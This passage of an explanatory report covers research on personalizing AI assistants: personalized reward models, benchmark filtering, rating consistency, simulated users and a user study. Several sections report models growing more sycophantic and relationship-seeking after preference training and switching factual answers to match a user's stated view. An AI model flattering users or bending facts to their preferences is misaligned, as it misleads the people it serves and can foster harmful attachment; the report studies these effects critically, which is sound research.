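| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
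| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

With richer records, these differences were no larger than the differences in people's own consistency. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and the gap by race was 1.8 points wider in simulations that used interviews alone than in those that used demographics.

Shor and colleagues found larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats in nearly all the models they compared by party. They also concluded that performance is much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans, though their figures for GPT-3.5 are mixed. The model's average error in estimating support for a policy was 27 percentage points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans. But it identified the majority view among Black Republicans on only half of the 30 policies, compared with 83% for white Republicans.

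## What does a reward model trained for one user gain?

A personalized reward model has a narrower task than a simulated survey respondent, because it only has to predict which of two responses a particular user would prefer. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two responses' scores into a probability:

*P*(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

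Suppose again that 70% of choices favour the shorter of two responses. A pooled model learns to score the shorter one 0.85 points higher. But the 70% could come from a population in which everyone picks the shorter response seven times out of ten, and then no model can predict more than 70% of choices correctly. It could also come from a population in which seven people in ten always pick the shorter response and the other three never do, and then a model trained for one user could predict every choice correctly.

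### Making the score personal

The most direct method is to train a separate reward model on each user's choices, but few users make enough choices to train one. Chatbot datasets typically contain between 5 and 25 usable comparisons per person. *EXACT* (2026) tested separate models for ten PRISM users with about 20 comparisons each. The models predicted the users' choices correctly 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the underlying language model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

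Most methods therefore share whatever they can between users. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, give each response several feature scores that are the same for everyone. Each user then has a personal weight for every feature:

user's score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Suppose the features are brevity and formality. Response A is short and casual, so its features are 1 and 0. Response B is long and formal, so its features are 0 and 1. If Ruth's weights are 2 and 1, A scores 2 and B scores 1, which gives her a 73% chance of preferring A. If Omar's weights are 0 and 1, he has a 27% chance of preferring A.

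Training looks for a small set of features that explains many users' choices, so nobody has to choose the features beforehand. Li and colleagues' method for survey answers used the same idea, giving each person a few numbers that controlled shared variations of a model.

A written profile can replace the weights. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) have a language model guess which response a user chose and explain why. They discard the explanations that led to wrong guesses and test the rest on other choices by the same user. The language model then writes a profile from the remaining explanations, and the system adds the most informative past choices as examples. People can read and correct such a profile more easily than a list of weights.

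The profiles may not be very specific, however. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from an AI, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each profile strongly matched its own user's statement. With the largest model they tried, 56% of the profiles did, but about 47% also matched a randomly chosen user's statement.

### Starting with a new user

When the features are already fixed, adding a user only requires estimating their weights. Shenfeld and colleagues do this with a logistic regression that keeps the weights small when there are few answers. They show the user the pairs of responses on which the current estimate is most uncertain. In their tests, 15 answers to pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 answers to random pairs.

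With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the method predicted that user's choices clearly better than a pooled model did. But language models simulated the users. In one dataset, each simulated user had two assigned traits, such as liking concise answers, so their preferences had the simple structure that the method assumes. The other dataset replaced the real PRISM ratings with simulated ones, because the method needs many people to judge the same responses and the real participants had judged responses to their own requests.

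*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes three widely used benchmarks whose users are also artificial. Two construct preferences from different aspects of response quality, and one builds each user from a combination of existing reward models. High accuracy on these benchmarks shows that a method can recover a rule researchers built in, but real people may not have preferences that follow a rule.

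For real users, the best evidence that more ratings help comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask questions and compare anonymous models' answers. Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional comparison, from 2 to 15. They did not fine-tune the model on other people's choices, which matters a great deal.

### Results on real choices

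Ryan and colleagues built the PersonalRewardBench benchmark from the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. The table shows how often two sizes of Llama model predicted which response a user preferred. A judge is an ordinary language model that answers from a prompt. The fine-tuned models are reward models trained on choices from the same two datasets.

| | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
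|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no user information | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographics | – | – | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Judge with profile and examples | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned, pooled | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned, with profile and examples | 69.7% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

Profiles and examples raised the judges' accuracy by 2 to 8 points. Fine-tuning on everyone's choices, with no information about the user, raised it by 9 to 15 points. Adding the profile and examples to a fine-tuned model changed its accuracy by −1.6 to +1.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

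Three earlier personalized reward models also did worse than the pooled one, scoring between 54% and 58% on PRISM with the 8B model. The comparison somewhat favored the pooled model, which could learn from the full datasets, including users with too few choices to personalize for. But a developer would have the same advantage, since choices from people who use a product only once can still help train a pooled model.

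Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, report clearer gains on the same benchmark. Their reward model reads a user's past choices and any stated wishes, infers what the user wants from this particular request, writes weighted criteria and scores each response against them. It can also repeat this process and average the scores, or add scores based on the histories of similar users. These are the results for the 8B model:

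| | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, scored once | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 scores from the user's history | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 scores from the user's history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from the user's history, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

With a single score per response, P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. With a 70B model, the gains were 2.3 and 2.8 points. Averaging several scores added several more points, but including scores based on similar users helped little more than sampling additional scores from the user's own history. On PRISM, scores based only on similar users were much less accurate than the pooled model's, so similar users' preferences were a poor substitute for the user's own choices.

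It isn't clear how much of P-GenRM's lead over the pooled model comes from information about the user. P-GenRM generates written reasoning before it scores and was trained in several stages, while the pooled model does no such reasoning and had no such training. Zhang and colleagues removed the training stages one by one and accuracy fell each time, but they didn't train the same model without the users' histories. Averaging many scores can also make a model more accurate without adding any new information about the user.

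A smaller test used the same model throughout, OpenAI's o3, and varied the facts it was given about PRISM participants. With no user information, o3 predicted their preferences correctly 62.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% with a profile inferred from the person's past choices, and 64.2% with the person's own description of how an AI should behave. A few sentences from the user were about as useful as the profile. Accuracy was highest, at 66.2%, when o3 had the profile, the description, and the importance the person gave to qualities such as factuality.

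### How the benchmarks choose their cases

PersonalRewardBench contains only part of the original data. Ryan and colleagues kept users with at least five comparisons, used GPT-4o-mini to pick out requests for which personalization could matter, and then kept only the pairs of responses on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. For PRISM, they also dropped pairs that the user had rated less than 10% apart.

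This filtering makes sense for comparing personalization methods, since pairs with an obviously better response reveal little about anyone's taste. But it makes the gain look larger than it would be in ordinary use. It kept 1,338 of 33,000 Arena conversations, or about 4%. If a method gained five points on those and nothing on the others, its overall gain would be 0.2 points. The filtering removed many conversations only because their users had made too few comparisons, so the true overall gain could be higher.

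The last filter also lowers the measured accuracy of judges without user information, because it selects the pairs on which such judges disagree. On the benchmark's PRISM pairs, o3 with no user information was right 56.3% of the time, compared with 62.4% in the smaller test, which appears to have used unfiltered data. Zhang and colleagues' full prompting method improved o3's accuracy by 7.5 points on the filtered pairs. The largest improvement in the smaller test was 3.8 points, though with different prompts.

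Other papers filter PRISM differently. *PEARL* (2026) kept only requests with four responses whose ratings spanned more than 30% of the scale, which left 18.5% of the data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) dropped anyone with fewer than six conversations. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when they all use PRISM.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions that people had asked, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. Instead of using real choices between responses, it had Gemini 3 Flash write one response to cover those points and another to avoid them. The reward model had to pick the one written to cover them. Without any information about the user, the best model was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, and many others reached about 70%.

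Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes overlap with what most people want. For example, someone asking about a problem at work may want advice on talking to their supervisor, but so would many others. The responses also differed in general quality. Those that covered the points scored 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness with human raters, while the others scored 4.3 to 4.6. Even a simple classifier that used only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time.

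Gemini's accuracy rose to 98–99% when it was given the list of points. Ma and colleagues treat the remaining gap of over 20 percentage points as room for personalization. But Gemini had written the responses from that same list, so this test is much easier than inferring a user's wishes from their history. Adding users' past questions to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned reward models, adding a profile improved 12 of 15 results with an 8B Llama model but only 5 of 15 with a 3B one.

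### Do the ratings reflect stable preferences?

A reward model can only learn a preference that the user has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They found 683 pairs with nearly identical requests, and in 136 of them (20%) the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

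The figure of 136 overstates the inconsistency, because the responses in 71 of these pairs were different and may have deserved different ratings. Only 44 pairs had the same request, response and model, and their ratings differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical cases received consistent ratings, so we can't calculate how often people contradict themselves.

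They explain the 44 cases with two ideas from research on human judgement. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that they had answered without having a real opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, they may choose A over B but rate B higher when judging each separately.

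Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one constructed preference, a person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. Four cases looked like careless rating, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. These are the researchers' interpretations of a small sample, and they acknowledge that others might class borderline cases differently.

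A user's ratings can be inconsistent even when their choices are consistent. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and someone who rates everything 20 points lower on a bad day will still rank the responses in the same order. A response may also get a lower rating because the alternatives beside it were better.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people choose between the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. When they had first called one response "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". By the rule for test-retest agreement, 68% agreement would put the best possible accuracy between 68% and 82%. With so few comparisons, though, the true agreement rate could easily be 10 points higher or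 lower.

One could reply that the standard formula already allows for inconsistency. It treats picking A three times out of four as a weak preference for A, with a score difference of 1.1, and having no preference as a difference of zero. Developers can also estimate separately how noisy each person or request is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this approach suits many constructed preferences, but they object that some variation comes from irrelevant things, such as wording or the order of the options, and that a model may learn these as if they were part of what people value.

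Ghafouri and colleagues support this with a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and excluding highly inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Inconsistent raters can therefore bias a pooled model as well as add noise. For a personalized model, noise may be the bigger problem. Arbitrary choices largely cancel out across thousands of users, but a few among one user's 20 comparisons can shift that user's weights considerably. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent ratings produces better reward models.

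### What carries over from surveys

Choosing between two responses is easier than answering an abstract question about values. The user can see both options, usually knows why they made the request, and may notice that one response is wrong or misses the point. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better. Converse's findings and the 61% of stable variance in the Twin-2K-500 answers may therefore be poor guides to how stable choices between responses are.

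Demographics are weak predictors here too, as the small gains for o3 and the Llama judges show. Researchers still need to compare every prediction with what people in general would choose, but this is harder than in a survey. PRISM participants wrote their own requests, so hardly any pair was judged by several people. Researchers therefore can't calculate an item mean for each pair and have to use a pooled model's prediction instead.

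That substitute can make knowing the user seem more or less useful than it is. If the pooled model is weak, a personalized model may beat it by learning more about what everyone likes. But the pooled model also reads the user's request, whose subject and wording may reveal something about the person. If so, the pooled model is already slightly personalized, and comparing against it would understate the gain from knowing the user.

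### From better scores to better responses

Predicting a user's choices is useful to an assistant only if it leads to responses the user likes more. A developer can generate several responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest, use the scores to guide the assistant while it writes, or train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. In each case, the reward model has to score new text, which may differ from the responses it was tested on.

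In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) used personalized reward models to guide a language model's writing. They ranked the methods by the reward models' accuracy and by how well the guided model favoured the preferred responses. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.08 to 0.31 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Some methods whose reward models differed in accuracy by 20 points gave almost the same results. With a 7-billion-parameter model, putting relevant past choices in the prompt produced text closer to the reference answers than the best personalized reward model did.

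Ma and colleagues ran a similar test with six general-purpose reward models. Each model picked the best of 16 responses, and a language model then judged how well the chosen response covered the points the user wanted. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy on Personalized RewardBench and the quality of their picks was 0.26. When they used the reward models for training instead, the correlation was 0.37. On the Arena and PRISM parts of PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

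Ma and colleagues present their benchmark as a faithful predictor of performance, but they compared only six models. With so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The least accurate of the six models was the second best at picking responses.

Neither study asked users which responses they preferred, but Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers compare 30 pairs each. They used the first 15 choices to set each volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, the volunteer chose between a response adapted to those weights and GPT-4o's ordinary one. The volunteers preferred the adapted response 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. This is encouraging, especially because the features came from simulated users. But the study didn't test responses adapted to the average volunteer, so some of the gain may have come from changes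 that nearly everyone liked.

In the memory study, 87 participants judged answers to their own past questions, written with or without access to their personal details. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the version written with their details 39% of the time and the other version 42%, and had no preference the rest of the time. Existing reward models and a language-model judge chose the version with personal details much more often than the participants did, and predicted the participants' clear preferences only about 59% of the time.

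The researchers then trained a small model on 12 features of the responses, such as whether an answer contained unwarranted assumptions about the user. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people who were not in its training data. The model had access to each person's memories, but its weights were the same for everyone. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning how people in general want an assistant to use information about them.

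## Do people prefer an assistant tuned to them, and can simulated users tell us?

The most direct test of personalization is to let people use several assistants without telling them which ones have information about them. Kirk and colleagues did this in September 2025 with 530 of the original PRISM participants, who were born in 52 countries. Nearly two years after the original study, they compared four models, all built on Meta's Llama:

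- The generic model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, as Meta released it.
- The prompted model had a description of the participant in its prompt. Some participants' descriptions contained only demographics, while others also had a summary that GPT-4o wrote from their stated wishes, conversations and ratings. Some participants got a 70-billion-parameter Llama instead of the smaller one.
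- The pooled model was the generic model after fine-tuning on all PRISM participants' ratings together.
- The personalized model learned from the same ratings, but training also produced a vector (a list of numbers) for each participant.

The vector takes up ten token positions before the user's request and is a weighted mixture of components that all users share. Both kinds of fine-tuning used direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula directly to the assistant. This makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

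Each participant completed four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. The original ratings had not covered emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants wrote one message, saw all four models' responses and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

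| | First choice | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

In the ratings, the personalized model led the pooled one by only 1.46 points out of 100. Pooled training alone achieved about three quarters of the personalized model's improvement over the generic model. The lead in ratings is probably not due to chance, but the first choices and final rankings were too close to show with confidence which of the two models people preferred.

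Even this small lead may not come entirely from information about the individual user, because the two models were also trained differently. A stricter test would give some participants another user's vector. If those participants liked the result as much as participants given their own vector did, information about the individual would explain none of the lead.

Participants also picked the response that seemed most personalized to them, and in 79.4% of rounds it was the one they liked best. The pooled model had no information about them, yet its responses seemed more personalized than those of the prompted model, which had a description of them. People are therefore poor judges of whether an assistant has information about them.

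### What the small model leaves open

The prompted model's poor result may not apply to the assistants people use today. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did not optimize the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better in leading products. The prompted model's rating also depended on how the user was described, averaging 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the summary. The personalized model averaged 65, which puts the generic model at about 59. The summary therefore seems to have made little difference, while the demographic description made responses worse. This comparison is rough because different participants saw each version.

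The experiment may also understate what personalized training can do. The original dataset has only about 45 ratings per person, and those ratings were nearly two years old by the time of the test. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have adapted to users through the topics they raised, and that people who disagree about much else still share many preferences about responses. More ratings per person might reveal differences that these data could not.

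### Longer, friendlier and more flattering

Fine-tuning made responses longer, and participants liked longer responses. First responses averaged 355 characters for the fine-tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the first choice by 1.57.

When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalized model's lead over the generic one fell from 5.78 to 3.26 rating points, and the pooled model's lead fell from 4.33 to 2.54. The personalized model's lead over the pooled one halved, to about 0.7 points. In first choices, the personalized model kept a slight advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model lost its advantage. In the final rankings, the personalized and pooled models were equally likely to come first.

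The adjustment could remove too much. Some users want more detail, so a longer response may be a real improvement for them. People may also talk longer with a model they like, so the length of a conversation may partly result from their preference.

GPT-5.4 then scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 for several traits. Sycophancy means excessive agreement and flattery, relationship-seeking means acting like a friend instead of a tool, and specificity means giving concrete, tailored detail. Multiplying how much fine-tuning increased each trait by how strongly that trait predicted ratings gives a rough idea of its importance:

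| | Increase after fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The two fine-tuned models scored about 7 points higher on average than the other two. If these correlations are causal, sycophancy and relationship-seeking account for about a quarter of that advantage, and specificity for about a third.

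This matters because the participants judged conversations that lasted minutes. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic AI makes people behave less considerately towards others, and that repeated use of a relationship-seeking AI can lead to emotional attachment. Someone may prefer an assistant that would leave them worse off after a year of use, and a developer who trains on such preferences will strengthen the traits that cause the harm.

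### Which methods people accept

At the end of the study, participants saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. The share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% over the same period, so much more experience had apparently not changed their general wishes.

But people can easily agree with their own earlier words, and 46.8% edited the text when invited to, although most edits were small. The descriptions were also general, with many people asking for honesty or a lack of bias. Such wishes can stay the same for years even if someone's ratings of particular responses vary from day to day.

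Participants also rated six ways of personalizing an assistant for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. The figures below are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| The user's written instructions | 76 |
| The user's ratings of responses | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood | 50 |
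| Facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | 36 |

Methods that ask the user averaged 74.2, compared with 52.5 for those that use information gathered in other ways. Excluding cameras and psychological profiling would shrink this gap from about 22 points to about 12. Chat history, which current assistants use heavily, scored 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control.

### The same experiment with simulated users

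Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its persona contained the person's demographics, values and description of ideal AI behaviour. In one version, the simulated user read the real person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

The researchers compared estimates of each model's overall strength from the real rankings with estimates from the simulated ones. They also checked how often the simulated user and the real person ranked the same model first.

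| | Correlation of model strengths | Same favourite as the person |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user reads the person's conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user holds its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings in the same round | – | 68.8% |
| Random guess | – | 25% |

The correlations are high, but they are based on only four models. The simulated users who read the real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, the reverse of the human ranking. They could identify a clearly better model but not the small difference that the experiment was meant to measure.

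The odds in the final rankings imply that people put the personalized model first about 33% of the time, so naming it as everyone's favourite would be right about that often. Simulated users who held their own conversations predicted individual favourites slightly less accurately than this constant guess, while simulated users who read the real conversations were about 7 percentage points more accurate than it.

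The 68.8% figure comes from turning each person's ratings into a ranking and comparing it with the ranking they gave directly in the same round. People gave the two answers minutes apart, so they might be less consistent if asked again after a few weeks. Even so, the simulated users were far below 68.8%.

Simulated users could match the group's overall preferences while getting individuals wrong, partly because they favoured whichever model came first in the prompt. Those who held their own conversations ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. For real people, the share ranged only from 23% to 29% across the four positions. Because the order was random, the bias helped every model equally in the totals, but it still made many individual predictions wrong. Asking each simulated user several times, with the models in different orders, might recover some of that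 accuracy.

Real and simulated users also both tended to favour longer, more specific and more sycophantic responses. These shared tastes help predict which model wins overall, but they don't distinguish one user from another.

The simulated conversations were less realistic. Simulated users often chose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent events. GPT-5.4 rated human messages 7.3 out of 10 for naturalness and simulated ones 2.3. Simulated users were also more flattering and often repeated details from their personas word for word.

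As a result, the models tended to become more sycophantic in their next response when a real user did, but slightly less sycophantic when a simulated user did. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss a cycle in which user and assistant flatter each other more and more.

Kirk and colleagues simulated users with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a simple persona prompt, so better simulations are possible. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) attributes many of the failures to assistant training. It argues that base models, which have not had that training, better reflect the variety in how people write and behave in conversation.

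### Judging on a user's behalf

Researchers doubted simulated judgements well before this experiment. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave language models a real person's persona and two responses, and asked which response that person preferred. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM and 63.5% on public-opinion questions, compared with 50% for random guessing. Dong and colleagues attributed the errors to personas that had little to do with the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals little about what they like to drink.

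To address this, they had the model rate its certainty and kept only the judgements with high ratings. On PRISM, GPT-4 was correct about 90% of the time when it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, but only 12% of cases met that threshold.

Another of their tests suggests that the persona contributed little on PRISM. When GPT-4 received only the least important feature of each persona, its overall accuracy was still 72.7%, almost the same as with the full persona. It was probably recognizing the response most people would prefer, and was most certain when one response was clearly better. On the opinion questions, where general quality matters less, the full persona raised accuracy from about 59% to 63%.

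On 300 of the opinion questions, GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, and the majority vote of three crowd workers who read the same personas was right 63.3% of the time. This suggests that the persona is the main limit on accuracy.

Later work replaced the persona with a person's own past judgements. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either response or choose neutral. It then showed language models up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgements, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons. With eight judgements and reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% for harmlessness judgements and from 50.0% to 55.8% for helpfulness.

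Some of that gain came from seeing any examples, whoever wrote the labels. Averaged over all models and prompts, accuracy was only 3 to 4 points higher with the annotator's own examples than with another annotator's. The method also did not clearly beat guessing each annotator's most common label. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the method was right 36% to 37% of the time, which He and colleagues treat as evidence that it predicts individuals' labels. However, with three possible labels, random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

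### Training and testing on the same simulation

These errors become harder to notice when simulated users supply both the training data and the test. Suppose a simulation picks formal answers for its older personas. A method trained on those choices will learn to give older users more formal answers. If the same simulation is then used to test the method, the score will be high even if real older users dislike those answers.

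An example shows how large the gap could be. A simulated user agrees with its human counterpart on 65% of choices between two responses, and a method trained on the simulation agrees with it 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the method agrees with the real person this often:

0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59

A method with a published score of 80% would then be right for real users 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Even a method that matched the simulation perfectly would be right for real users only 65% of the time.

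Shenfeld and colleagues tested their reward features on both simulated users and real volunteers, so the two can be compared. Simulated users preferred the adapted responses 83% of the time after giving 10 answers and 85% after giving 20. Real volunteers preferred them 67% of the time. The method still worked for the volunteers, but considerably less well than the simulated test suggested.

Such human tests are rare. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 papers on personalization from ACL 2025, a leading language-technology conference. Eighteen used datasets of synthetic users and 17 used language models as judges, but only two included studies with the people who would use the system.

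Some papers check their judge against a second model or against other people. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two language models favoured the same answer in 80.7% of comparisons where neither was indifferent. The paper's two authors agreed on only 69.6% of the comparisons they both labelled. Agreement between models may therefore reflect shared assumptions that a real user need not hold.

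*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with the majority choice of its human annotators 90% of the time. The annotators were graduate students who read a user's profile and chose the response that seemed more personalized and useful. This shows that the judge interprets a profile much as other readers do, but not that the user would make the same choice.

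Balepur and colleagues built a system that suggests ways to tailor a research report to the user's interests, then writes the report. Language-model judges preferred its personalized suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. In a pilot study, five people liked the personalized and generic suggestions about equally, although all five preferred the personalized reports to generic ones.

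In later interviews, 21 users found 73% of the system's output satisfactory but identified nine kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed, such as overstating how much the user knew about a subject. The researchers also had language models predict the users' satisfaction, but the models never did better than always guessing the most common rating.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found a similar gap using material from 50 real users' conversations. Human annotators judged personalized responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges gave the personalized responses inflated scores. The annotators were not the users, so this too is indirect evidence about what users want.

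Synthetic conversations also made it look easier to learn about a user. Annotators found problems with a further 22% of the facts a model extracted when it worked from real conversations instead of synthetic ones. The most common problem was generalizing from too little evidence, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. Models also marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant to a new request than people did.

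### Narrower answers and more agreement

Preference tests can miss harms that users don't notice. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these harms in 13 models. Each model answered questions with no personal information, with a profile, with past conversations, or with both. The profiles contained ten facts, including age, education, health and preferences.

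To score answers to requests for advice, the researchers pooled about 20 options per question that models had suggested to many different personas. A language model then marked which options would be useful to each persona, and the researchers counted how many of those an answer included. In another test, a language model scored how much answers to factual questions drifted towards the user's preferences, with 100 meaning no drift.

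| | Useful options, no profile | Useful options, with profile | Resistance, no profile | Resistance, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 34% | 76 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 40% | 49 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 37% | 55 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 50% | 100 | 47 |

This measure counts only options that suit the user, so a personalized answer isn't penalized for leaving out unsuitable ones. It may still overstate the harm, because a short list with more detail about each option could be more helpful than a long one. The omissions varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health, so some users may never hear of useful options that the model would suggest to others.

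The evidence for sycophancy is stronger. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. The correct answers didn't depend on the user, so the models were adopting the user's view when they should have been neutral.

Past conversations generally did less harm than profiles, but they can also affect answers to unrelated questions. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys a lively home full of people and wants to buy something for a moody cat. The stored preference has nothing to do with the cat, but it affects the model's answer.

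These results come from a stress test and do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues created artificial past conversations designed to lead the models into using irrelevant information. They also used language models as judges. Six people checked 102 of the judgements and agreed with 84% to 90% of them, but in the sycophancy test they saw the judge's score and explanation first, which may have influenced them.

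Having the model first consider whether it needed the personal information solved only part of the problem. With both a profile and past conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personal references rose from 16 to 91 out of 100. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20 to 48, still far below its score of nearly 100 without personal information. The share of useful options in its answers rose only from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% without personal information.

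## What is wrong with deciding for a person from what similar people want?

Acting on a prediction of what someone wants can seem disrespectful if the prediction is based on what similar people want, even when it is right. Medical ethicists have argued about this for years, because some patients can't say which treatment they want and somebody has to decide for them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) traces the idea of using statistics for these decisions back to 2007.

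### When relatives have to guess

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors first look for an advance directive, a document in which the patient recorded their wishes. Most people never write one, and many directives don't cover the situation that arises. In either case, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen.

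Relatives often guess wrongly which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes the same team's review of 16 studies, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). In these studies, people said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates independently predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make the predictions more accurate.

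Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a simple rule drawn from opinion polls. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the scenarios the rule applied to were easier.

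The rule gives the same prediction for every patient in a given situation, much like predicting the most common answer for everyone. Knowing the patient therefore gave surrogates no advantage over it in overall accuracy. Surrogates may still know something about how the patient differs from others, but lose that advantage by misjudging what people in general want, as digital twins seem to do.

### Two kinds of predictor

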